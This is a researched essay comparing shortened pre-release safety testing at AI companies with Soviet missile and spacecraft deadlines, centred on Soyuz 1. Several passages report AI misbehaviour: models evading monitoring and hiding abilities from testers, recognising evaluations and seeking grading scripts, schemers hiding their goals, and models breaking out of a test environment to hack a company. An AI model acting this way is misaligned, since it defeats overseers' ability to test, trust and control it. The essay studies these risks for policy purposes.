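# Shortened safety testing before AI releases compared with Soviet test deadlines

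## What is being compared: safety tests before AI releases and Soviet deadlines

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Between 2023 and 2025, journalists reported, and plaintiffs alleged in court, that some of these companies had timed launches around their rivals' and cut the time for these tests. Soviet engineers worked to fixed deadlines for decades. Factories had to meet their targets by the last day of the plan period, and missile and spacecraft builders sometimes had to be ready for a political holiday.

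At least on the surface, both cases involve a short test window, the time between testers receiving a model or machine and its scheduled release or launch. Management can shorten the window by setting an earlier date, or designers can shorten it by handing over their work late while the date stays the same.

### What happens before an AI release

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its release. Several large developers also publish a safety framework that states which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. One current example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts these risks into four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological,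 radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation of people, for instance in elections; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

OpenAI defines three tiers of model ability for biological and chemical weapons. In the bottom tier, a model offers little more help than a search engine. A model reaches the middle tier when it gives real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It reaches the top tier when it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous weapon, or could run the whole engineering process itself with laboratory equipment.

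Testers cannot check for this by letting an amateur make a weapon, so they measure substitutes. They give the model batches of tasks, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out the danger. Because a high score does not prove it, specialists then probe the model by hand (red-teaming), and outside organisations may run long evaluations of their own. OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. The length of the test window matters because testers with more time can make more attempts.

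Testers also attack the safeguards to see whether a determined user could get help that the model ought to refuse. They study the model's own behaviour too, such as whether it deceives people or evades the controls on it. At OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control, a model could plant software flaws that expert reviewers miss, and could evade monitoring of its written reasoning. Such a model might also hide its abilities from testers, which makes this kind of testing harder than testing knowledge of chemistry. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing before it.

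Company staff do most of the safety testing. An outside evaluator is any organization other than the developer that tests a model. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that models can finish on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Some governments also have institutes that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input.

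Outside evaluation of AI models was changing in the autumn of 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the scheme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that access alone may not be enough to establish whether a model is safe. California and dozens of countries want to make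 audits by evaluators compulsory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The company developing a model decides whether to release it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the proposed release and makes a recommendation. If the risk remaining after safeguards is higher than OpenAI accepts, it holds the model back until it has added safeguards that lower the risk. OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and at launch it publishes a system card, a report of the model's safety tests and their results.

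The framework sets no minimum testing period. Under its text, OpenAI could comply by testing for three months or for one week, as long as it completed the evaluations and its judgement, which it describes as "holistic", favoured release.

### How a Soviet date arose

In Soviet industry, deadlines came from the state plan. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) describes how the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities, which planners turned into quotas for ministries and regions. The ministries and regional authorities then split the quotas among factories, farms and offices. Each factory received a plan target, an output or completion date that it had to meet. The target had the force of law, and managers' bonuses and careers depended on how their factory performed against it.

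Storming (*shturmovshchina* in Russian) was the rush at the end of a plan period, when a factory that had been short of materials for weeks tried to meet its target in the last few days. It was poorly suited to complex production, according to *Shock Workers*, an account on Seventeen Moments, a university website on Soviet history.

In practice, the deadline was less firm than it was on paper. Harrison cites émigrés who told the economist Joseph Berliner, for a 1957 book, that managers frequently chose to "prolong the day", meaning they counted goods finished after the deadline as finished on time. Inspectors with the power to refuse rushed goods might have curbed these practices, but in most civilian factories the inspectors worked for the factory. The government did not introduce state acceptance, which gave outside inspectors the power to reject a factory's goods, until 1987.

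Missile and space engineers also had plans to fulfil, but leaders or designers chose some of their dates so that a Soviet achievement would coincide with a political holiday or meeting. These were anniversary deadlines. After the first Sputnik launched on 4 October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the engineers to launch a second satellite in time for 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Boris Chertok, one of the engineers, recalled that they had only a month and could not just send up the same ball again. They launched Sputnik 2 four days before the anniversary. According to The Moscow Times' *Space race started with a cosmic blunder* (2017), it weighed more than 500 kilograms and carried the dog Laika.

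Other Soviet deadlines were moved because of test results. In a decree on the first satellites (in English translation in the UMD Digital Archive), the government asked for two launches in July 1957, at the start of the International Geophysical Year, but only after one or two favourable flights of the R-7, the missile that was to carry them. The R-7 then failed several times in a row, according to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, and Sputnik did not launch until October. So even in a race with the United States, the Soviet government could make a deadline depend on test results and keep to that condition.

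A State Commission, a temporary body of officials, officers and designers, gave formal approval for a launch. Lardier's *The State commissions for the rockets and satellites programs in Soviet Union* dates the first commission to 1947, for the launching of German V-2 missiles. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers appointed each commission by decree, and its members included the customer, often the military, and the machine's main designers. The Sputnik commission included six chief designers, along with deputy ministers and senior officers. According to a note in the UMD Digital Archive, Sergei Korolev, the leading designer of Soviet spacecraft, was a deputy chairman of the commission for the 1960 Mars probes.

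For example, the commission for the R-16, a missile that exploded on its pad in October 1960, met on 3 October, reviewed the test results so far, approved the list of launch personnel and set the launch for 23 October, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Testing at the launch range had begun on 26 September, which left 27 days for tests there. A commission could also meet again in the last hours before a launch. Before Soyuz 1, the 1967 flight that killed its cosmonaut, the commission declared everything ready at a "launch meeting" and, according to RussianSpaceWeb, fuelling went ahead. The political leadership ranked above the commission. For one of the Vostok spacecraft, leaders approved both the launch and the text of the news report about it in a single resolution, now held in copy in the UMD Digital Archive.

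In both systems, the people who built the technology help decide whether to go ahead with it. Soviet designers also needed the agreement of several ministries and the armed forces, but this would have been a stronger check than a company's internal advisory group only if those officials felt free to refuse.

### The questions on which the comparison turns

A short test window in both places does not make the two cases alike. Five questions matter more:

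- Who sets the date? A Soviet date usually came from above. An AI company picks its own, though its managers may feel that a rival's launch has picked it for them.
- Does the date weaken the tests? A short window does harm only if the testers drop or hurry something that they would otherwise have done properly, and extra people or better tools might make up for lost days.
- Who can stop the launch, and would that person really do it with everything ready and the leadership waiting?
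- What does a missed fault do? A rocket with a bad valve can destroy itself in seconds. A model with a dangerous flaw may go on working for months, and its developer can alter it after release.
- Who bears the blame, and how soon do outsiders learn that there is any blame to bear?

Readers can agree on the facts and still disagree about how alike the two cases are, depending on what they want from the comparison. Whether the pressure came from a party secretary or a competitor hardly matters to someone interested in how it affects testers, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove it, because a remedy for government decrees does little to reduce market pressure.

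### Two bodies of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about short test windows at AI companies is recent and partial, and comes from people with a stake in it. Journalists rely on anonymous staff, as they did when reporting on the hurried tests before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in 2024. These sources may know one team's work in detail but very little about the rest of the company, and readers can't tell how much they know. System cards and safety frameworks are public, but the developer writes them and decides what to include. Legal complaints can be specific, but their claims are one side's allegations until a court has tested them. Outsiders rarely see the internal schedules that would show how long testers had with each model.

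The Soviet evidence has almost the opposite faults. There is now a lot of it, but it came out decades late. *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) divides Russian writing on the space programme into works from before 1988, when censors prevented any impartial account, and later works, from when the archives began to open. Siddiqi starts with an internet discussion, more than forty years after the flight, of how Laika died. Some people thought that her oxygen had run out, others that an automatic injection had poisoned her, and others that she had burned up with the capsule, but nobody could cite an authority. She died of heat within hours of lift-off, as The Moscow Times reports.

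From 1989 on, historians gained access to the diaries of General Nikolai Kamanin, which his son published in instalments. Memoirs such as Chertok's followed, along with official documents on the R-16, including the findings of the commission that investigated it. In his bibliographic essay at the end of the same NASA volume, Siddiqi cautions that when he wrote, Western researchers still could not use the archives of the government, the party and the design bureaus, and had to rely on what Russian historians with access had published.

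Participants' memories are less reliable than dated documents. According to RussianSpaceWeb, two officers who took part in the R-16 tests gave different dates for the government decree creating the State Commission, one February 1960 and the other September. People looking back on a failure also tend to remember the quarrels. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, describes this tendency in accounts of the N-1, the Soviet moon rocket. Gridlock among managers, limited technology and shortages had hampered the N-1 from the start, yet participants and journalists kept returning to a clash between Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko. Such accounts could easily leave out missing test time.

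Harrison ranks court and party files above émigré interviews and the Soviet press as evidence about Soviet factories. The émigrés whom Western scholars interviewed had mostly held junior posts and were recalling distant events, and the press was censored. Officials kept the court and party files for their own use, but these cover only the offences that somebody detected and reported. When Moscow ordered a crackdown on falsified plan reports in 1946, eight of the Soviet republics sent in no returns.

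Famous accidents mislead in a different way. Investigators look for shortcuts after an explosion and usually find some, but a rushed launch that goes well brings medals and less scrutiny. Sputnik 2 was launched on a month's notice, which people seldom remember, though they remember the dog it carried. According to Siddiqi's account for NASA, Korolev hastily prepared two more successful missions to please the party leaders: the first flight with more than one cosmonaut, in 1964, and the first spacewalk, in 1965.

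A list of disasters can show how often haste came before them, but working out how often haste leads to disaster also requires counting the hurried launches that succeeded and the unhurried ones that failed. The AI record has the same gap, because when a model is released after a week of tests and causes no visible trouble, journalists have little to investigate and plaintiffs have nothing to sue over.

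## Three views of how far the likeness goes

Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of Soviet test deadlines with safety testing at AI companies. The closest is a short online note by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy. Most other relevant writers cover only one side. Historians describe Soviet rockets and weapons, while AI researchers, lawyers and companies describe AI testing. Their arguments suggest three views of how far the likeness goes. None of these writers has defended a whole view, so none should be held responsible for steps that rest on someone else's evidence.

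### Any race for a date squeezes the tests

On the first view, it makes little difference who owns the programme:

1. The people who run a prominent technical programme gain a lot, and gain it at once, by finishing first or on the promised day.
2. The harm that a test might prevent is uncertain and comes later, and much of it falls on other people.
3. When design work overruns and the date stays put, the lost days come out of the tests.
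4. Test results usually leave room for judgement, and managers who want to launch will use that room.
5. All of this is as true of a company as of a government.

Rushing to meet a deadline would probably reduce testing at an AI company much as it did in the Soviet space programme.

O'Keefe's note is about what the people in charge stand to gain. It draws on a podcast interview with John Strausbaugh, who has written a history of the Soviet space programme. Strausbaugh said the Soviets cut corners on safety largely because Khrushchev wanted "firsts", which brought prestige and propaganda more than any immediate military or technical benefit. For the 1964 flight, for example, they squeezed three cosmonauts into a capsule meant for one, which left no room for proper spacesuits. O'Keefe took this as evidence that the glory of being first might be enough to make AI companies cut corners, even without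 the large material rewards that people usually worry about. If so, a remedy aimed only at profits would leave some of the pressure in place.

One person replied that Khrushchev had also had little to lose, since he presumably didn't care much about a few cosmonauts' lives. O'Keefe accepted this and said he should have given it more thought. Another reply was that stories of cut corners in nuclear or biological weapons work would be more convincing, partly because such work is closer to AI and partly because Khrushchev was not completely heartless. This last point presumably meant that an accident there would have threatened people he did care about.

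Both replies seem right. A leader who risks three volunteers' lives for a headline has shown that he will accept what he sees as a small loss in exchange for prestige. It doesn't follow that a chief executive would risk mass death for it. O'Keefe's evidence is also thin, because it comes from one listener's summary of a podcast.

The loss of the American space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a better-documented case. A former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards discusses it in *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended postponing it because of the freezing weather. NASA's managers pushed back until Thiokol's managers agreed to go ahead. The cold had stiffened the O-rings, the seals that kept hot gas inside the boosters. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds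 after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, described how schedule pressure weakens safety rules. Managers adjust the criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments", until they can certify the flight in time, and rarely break the rules openly. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, and because those flights returned safely, NASA concluded that erosion was tolerable. Feynman considered the erosion a warning, because the design did not allow for any. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

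The Challenger launch shows that this kind of pressure was not unique to the Soviet Union. The United States had a free press and independent courts, and NASA had no plan target or revolutionary anniversary to meet. Its engineers were free to object, and they did. NASA still hurried the launch, for reasons that communism cannot explain.

The Soviet system may still have made the pressure worse or more common, and one accident can't settle whether it did. Challenger also doesn't show what market pressure does to tests, because NASA was a state programme too, and Thiokol, though a private company, gave way to its customer rather than to a competitor.

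The evidence for that has to come from AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Their word carries some weight because they are insiders. But they were writing about the pace of AI development in general, and a company could develop models quickly and still give its testers enough time.

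*Reflections on safety* also contains the best counter-example to the first view. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the integrity of submarine hulls. It has not lost a certified submarine since. It did lose the Scorpion in 1968, but that submarine had not been certified, in part because of schedule pressure. The same navy therefore gave in to schedule pressure on one submarine while resisting it on others. A race to meet a date may well put pressure on testing everywhere, but some organisations have people with the authority to refuse to cut tests and the habit of doing so. The second view is about whether the Soviet Union had such people and whether AI companies do.

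### The Soviet system had nobody to push back

The argument for treating the Soviet record as a special case goes like this:

1. Every organisation with a deadline is tempted to skimp on tests. How much harm this does depends on whether anyone can stop it or make it pay.
2. Staff can object, customers can go elsewhere, and injured people can sue.
3. In the Soviet Union, officials outvoted objectors, customers had no other supplier, and the authorities seldom enforced the laws on quality.
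4. An AI company's staff can resign and talk to journalists, its customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon, and a court can order it to pay damages.

The Soviet record would then be a poor guide to what AI companies will do.

The evidence about dissent comes from Siddiqi's *Fifty years later* in The Space Review. He names three underlying causes of the death on Soyuz 1: pressure to fly after a gap of almost two years, anniversaries coming up in 1967, and, "perhaps most important", a system that did not encourage dissent, especially over launches. At least three senior people objected at different stages, but majorities at various meetings overruled them. Siddiqi blames a technological culture that accepted high risks under constant political pressure, rather than any single person.

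Two of his three causes are pressure to meet a date, so supporters of the first view could quote him too. He also points out that none of the objectors considered the possibility of the parachute failure that killed the cosmonaut. Listening to them would have delayed the flight but might not have saved the cosmonaut's life.

The evidence about suppliers and courts comes from the Soviet arms industry. In *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, Markevich and Harrison (2006) studied formerly secret files of the army and the arms factories from the late 1920s to the late 1940s. Weapons are what economists call experience goods, because buyers learn their quality mainly by using them. In an ordinary market, a dissatisfied buyer goes to another supplier, but the Soviet army had no other supplier.

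In arms factories too, the quality inspectors worked for the director. One chief inspector refused to pass defective goods without a written instruction. The director backed down, then sacked him two months later. The law made managers criminally liable for poor quality, but the authorities rarely enforced it, and by 1939 a 1933 decree had no practical effect. Buyers could also claim damages through arbitration, but this was slow, and they would still need the same supplier afterwards.

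The files also contain evidence that doesn't fit. The army stationed officers called military agents in the factories, and they could reject goods. At two armament factories in 1946 and 1947, they rejected more than 40 per cent of the output. But they rarely enforced deadlines, and sometimes helped managers to "prolong the day" in their reports. So in peacetime the Soviet system could let a date slip to protect quality, if the buyer had the power to refuse the goods. Aircraft designers also competed with one another, so the system wasn't entirely without rivalry.

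The agents' standards slipped during the Second World War, when the army needed weapons at once. Only 7 per cent of the tanks they accepted from one factory in 1942 were free of defects. The factory had been hastily assembled from evacuated plants, which explains part of this. Urgency probably explains some of the rest, which supports the first view.

Markevich and Harrison built a small model of how far such a buyer can raise quality. In it, industry left to itself would supply goods of quality *q₀*. Each period, the army hopes for quality slightly better, by an amount *γ*, than it got last time. It rejects a share of the goods equal to *β* times the gap between the quality it hoped for and the quality it received. *β* is less than 1 because the army puts up with some poor goods to keep the supplier's goodwill. Industry dislikes rejections, so if the army rejected a share *r* last time,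 industry now supplies quality *q₀* + *αr*, where *α* measures how strongly it responds.

When quality stops changing, the gap is *γ*. The army then rejects a share *βγ* of the goods, and quality settles at *q₀* + *αβγ*. So even a buyer with no alternative supplier can raise quality, as long as it rejects goods and the rejections hurt the supplier. If *α* or *β* is zero, quality stays at *q₀*.

This matters for AI because an outside evaluator generally has no power to refuse a model. In the formal model, its *β* is zero, so any influence must come from elsewhere, such as publicity. Evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that since companies give evaluators access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Soviet quality inspectors were in a similar position, although Chan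 was able to describe the problem to a reporter.

Competition gives customers a choice, but it also creates the race. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a clause that a Soviet factory with a monopoly had no reason to write. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

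Customers also can't do much about the worst risks. The law professor Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that users who suffer harm can switch to another company, but third parties have no such leverage. Someone killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have been a customer. Weil therefore relies on liability. He argues that if companies have to pay for the harm they do to outsiders, they will spend money on preventing it, including on tests before release. Liability also doesn't require regulators to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is.

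*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI. People have begun to sue AI companies, but Weil himself thinks ordinary negligence law is too weak to discipline them. He expects courts to ask only whether a company followed well-established safety practices. If a week of testing became normal, a company could presumably defend itself by showing it had tested for a week.

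Weil prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. Under Rhode Island law as he described it, the victims would have to prove that the developer had neglected some specific precaution, which might be impossible. He helped to design a bill there to close the gap. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed strict liability for catastrophic harm in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It argued that the most powerful AI companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. Both proposals aim to create the discipline that the second view assumes already exists.

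Liability could even make the tests worse. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that fear of being sued will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A thorough test may produce a document that a plaintiff later uses as evidence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as part of the answer, but concludes that liability after the event is inadequate by itself and "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate the risks properly.

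The second view is therefore better supported on the Soviet side than on the AI side. Siddiqi, Markevich and Harrison document how weak Soviet objectors, buyers and victims were. The claim that their American counterparts are strong enough is mostly a prediction. Challenger counts against it, since Thiokol's engineers lived in a country with courts and newspapers and were still overruled the night before the launch.

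### A short window can still hold a strong test

Both of these views assume that cutting the test window weakens the test. On the third view, that doesn't follow:

1. What matters about a test is what it can find, which is different from how many days it takes.
2. Computers can run many automated tests at once, so testers can make the same checks in less time.
3. Many releases are modest updates to models that testers have already examined.
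4. Testers can start on early versions, so the days between the final version and the release leave out part of the work.
5. The gravest harms may begin before release, while a company is training a model or using it internally. Extra days just before the release would come too late for these.

A short window, on this argument, is poor evidence that a company has tested badly, and lengthening it may be a poor remedy.

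OpenAI made the points about automation and smaller updates in April 2025, in the announcement that also contained the clause on rivals. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times had just reported that the company now allowed days for tests that used to take months. OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests, and experts still did "deep dives" to check that these measured the right things.

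OpenAI also tests checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it is finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. OpenAI gives outside testers early checkpoints too, as it describes in *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

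These are a company's own explanations, some of them given in response to criticism, and outsiders can't easily check them. "Almost identical" could be true and still leave out an important late change. Automation also helps outside evaluators less than it helps OpenAI's staff. Axios reported that evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage limits before they can finish. This limited access makes their shortage of time worse.

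Soyuz 1 offers some support for the view that the number of days spent testing is the wrong measure. Engineers had tested the same parachute system in at least four drops without finding the fault, and a fifth drop a week later might not have found it either. But this doesn't support running the same tests faster, because a test designed to find the wrong thing will miss the fault at any speed.

The case for testing earlier comes mainly from people outside the large developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, commented on X: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a clever model with goals its developer did not intend will already do harm during training or internal tests, so a check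 between the end of training and the release comes after the danger has started.

Hobbhahn had held a similar position for a while. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo, Hobbhahn and colleagues argued that developers will be the first to use the most advanced systems, inside their own companies, which makes internal use a key source of risk. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) states more bluntly that pre-deployment testing "does nothing" to catch a model misbehaving in training or internal use.

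Late tests are also less reliable because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described models that searched for the grading script and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Awareness of being tested was 1 to 2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in some experimental models. When researchers removed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. A clean result may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test, and another month of similar tests wouldn't fix that.

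*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, published by Hobbhahn's organisation in July 2026, sets out an alternative. The essay is about scheming, where a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. To escape detection in its finished form, a scheming model must misbehave only when it can get away with it, and its reasoning must be too obscure for people to follow. The author argues that a model probably has to learn both during training, and that early on it will make clumsy attempts and spell out some of its reasoning in words. This evidence may fade as training continues, so an examiner who sees only the final version may miss it.

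The author suggests three levels of access for outside examiners:

- They could test intermediate checkpoints, to catch a bad tendency while it still shows.
- They could inspect the training data, to learn whether the model earned rewards for scheming.
- They could review the developer's decisions during training. A developer that keeps correcting whatever looks bad may end up with a model that only looks good.

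The author is "very uncertain" about the underlying premise, but thinks it more likely than not that scheming would be detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect in the final version. This can't yet be checked against a real schemer because nobody has caught one.

Such examinations could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. But they may still be rushed, because training has its own schedule. The same essay's author has the impression that developers' alignment work (the effort to make models behave as intended) is "already very rushed" during model development. METR's proposal is less exposed to this problem. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising for the risk of misaligned models than assessing one model when it goes public. A company can't bring such an assessment forward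 or cut it short by changing a launch date, as long as someone else sets the schedule.

OpenAI moved some way towards Hobbhahn's position that August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Another essay from the same summer, *Beware delaying public deployment*, goes further than Hobbhahn. It tentatively recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps using a powerful model while the public falls further behind in understanding what AI can do. The essay applies the same argument to liability, which might delay public releases but leave internal use untouched, because internal use causes no direct harm for anyone to sue over. If the essay is right, the courts on which the second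 view relies would focus on public release when they should focus on the internal use that comes before it.

OpenAI and Hobbhahn are partly on the same side, but their arguments conflict. OpenAI argues that its tests are still good enough in less time, while Hobbhahn argues that final tests can't do the most important part of the job, however long they take. He has not defended short windows, and he doesn't support companies cutting their final tests without adding earlier ones.

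### Facts that would decide between them

A good deal of this disagreement is about facts that somebody could establish.

If ownership makes no difference, test windows in both companies and state programmes should shrink when a rival is about to launch and lengthen again when no rival is close to launching. Verifying this would require internal schedules, which outsiders rarely see, and a record of which checks the testers dropped.

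The Soviet system's defects matter more to the comparison if objections influence decisions at AI companies. It would help to know whether staff or outside evaluators have ever changed a release date, and whether they have done so more often than objectors changed the date of a Soviet launch. It would also help to know how companies act when they expect to be sued. Weil predicts that they will test more, while Ramakrishnan fears that they will look less closely at new risks.

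The claim about automation is the easiest to test. Researchers could take a model that a company had cleared in a week, give it to another team for three months, and count the dangerous abilities that only the longer test revealed. If there were hardly any, the first view could be right about the pressure but wrong about the damage. Testing Apollo's claim would require comparing the finished model with its earlier versions, which only the developers have. Researchers would also need to find out whether companies added any testing during training as they cut the days before release.

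## Who sets the date

Soyuz 1, the April 1967 flight that killed the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov, only partly fits the usual account that the Kremlin set Soviet launch dates. It is probably the best-documented hurried Soviet launch, and historians have recordings of Komarov's radio traffic as well as late diaries and memoirs. AI companies, in the usual account, choose their own release dates by watching their rivals. Accounts of AI launches since 2023 rest mostly on anonymous staff and the companies' replies.

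### Three failed test flights

Soyuz was a new spacecraft with an ambitious first crewed mission. One cosmonaut would go up alone, three more would follow the next day in a second ship, and the two ships would dock. Two of the three would crawl across to the first ship in spacesuits and return to Earth in it. A Moon landing might require a similar transfer, and no Soviet spacecraft had yet docked with another. In a rebuttal that Gizmodo quoted, Siddiqi dates the plan to 1965, which contradicts accounts that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in 1967, came up with it for a holiday.

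Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over the design bureau. Mishin's engineers tried three times to fly a Soyuz without a crew. Siddiqi describes these attempts in The Space Review and, in more detail, in his history for NASA. In November 1966 the first ship could not orient itself for re-entry and blew up. In December the second launch aborted, and the launch crew went back to the pad to inspect the rocket. The escape system then fired its engine into the spacecraft's fuel tanks, and the explosion wrecked the pad and killed an officer. Engineers had tested the escape system three days earlier, but they weren't checking for fire and had left the spacecraft's tanks empty.

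The third ship reached orbit in February 1967, used up the propellant in its main attitude control system and came down on the frozen Aral Sea, where it sank through the ice. Engineers found a small hole in the bottom. A crew would have died, because the air would have leaked out and Soyuz cosmonauts did not wear spacesuits for the return.

Failed tests delayed the crewed mission. In the autumn of 1966 the planners intended to fly it in early January. After the December explosion they postponed it to March, to allow time to refit the one remaining pad for double launches, and then to late April. But the designers protected the schedule where they could. They had made the hatch so narrow that a cosmonaut in a spacesuit could barely get out through it and would find it almost impossible to get into the other ship. Mishin and his superior at the ministry refused to widen it on the first few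 ships because a redesign would have taken months, so the engineers moved the suit's backpack to the waist instead.

Siddiqi remarks that an outsider would have expected another uncrewed flight after the one in February. Mishin asked the people responsible for each system whether it was ready for a cosmonaut, and most of them recommended going ahead. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head in Mishin's bureau, objected that the strengthened heat shield had not been tested enough. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*, he was apparently the only dissenter at the decisive meeting, which probably took place on 14 February.

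The majority argued, not very convincingly, that the crew could make up for problems that testing had not fixed. During the February flight, before anyone knew about the hole, most members of the State Commission believed that a pilot could have worked the failed systems by hand. General Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, even recorded some satisfaction in his diary that the faults showed the need for a pilot, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*.

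### The reasons for flying in April

No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965. In the same period NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions, some with dockings and spacewalks. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and outside analysts expected it to delay the American Moon programme by at least a year. Siddiqi thinks the fire gave Soviet engineers some hope that they could still win. In March, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that the Soviet side had not committed to a particular date, and implied that the Americans had died from unnecessary haste.

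Soviet leaders did, however, care about several dates. May Day was a major Soviet holiday. The leaders of the Soviet bloc were meeting in late April at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, where Brezhnev could have boasted of a success. The leadership also wanted two cosmonauts to have flown around the Moon by the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution in November. Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary who oversaw the space industry, and Leonid Smirnov, the chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, had set a compressed schedule for that flight. Mishin's bureau was working on both Soyuz and the lunar flight, so a delay to Soyuz would have made the lunar date even harder to meet.

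It is less certain that anyone ordered Mishin to launch Soyuz 1 by a particular day. RussianSpaceWeb cites at least one Russian source that says Ustinov set the deadline and personally pressed Mishin to fly on the eve of the Karlovy Vary meeting. Siddiqi writes more cautiously that there is "reason to believe" the planners aimed roughly at May Day. The launch date, 23 April, is consistent with either occasion. Brezhnev was in Karlovy Vary when Ustinov telephoned him the next day to report Komarov's death.

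In a 1990 interview, Mishin complained that ignorant officials had always shouted at engineers to hurry, but he denied that deadlines had anything to do with mistakes by his deputies. He said nobody in charge of a system would have approved the flight without being certain that the system worked. He had a reason to say both things, since he wanted to blame his superiors for the pressure and defend his bureau's technical judgement.

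### The last nine days

The State Commission met at the launch site in Kazakhstan on the evening of 14 April. Siddiqi writes in The Space Review that technical heads reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, including some in the communications and orientation systems. RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Soyuz-1 mission* lists 29 open issues on Komarov's ship and 20 on the other. The lower figures may leave out faults that engineers had already fixed.

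Colonel Anatoly Kirillov, who commanded the launch personnel, told the meeting that testing had found hundreds of issues and that the ships were still "undercooked". Mishin became furious and said he would teach Kirillov how to work. Kirillov complained afterwards that if anything went wrong, Mishin could hide behind his academic rank, while he himself would lose his post at the very least.

The commission nevertheless cleared the ships for fuelling, which could not be reversed. It allowed eight days for the remaining preparations and chose provisional launch dates of 24 and 25 April. Formally, then, a committee at the launch site set the date by counting forward from the decision to start fuelling, without taking any holiday into account. But the holiday may well explain why the committee was in such a hurry to start.

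Ustinov, whom some accounts blame for the deadline, was worried too. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he telephoned chief designer Mishin that same day, nine days before the flight, to express his concern and told him to call Brezhnev. Mishin apparently then asked Brezhnev to approve the launch.

In March, Kamanin assured the Military-Industrial Commission of his "full confidence" in the flight, adding, "We believe Mishin." On 15 April he wrote in his diary that he was no longer fully confident, but had no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object". He thought perhaps they had all grown too used to Korolev's optimism.

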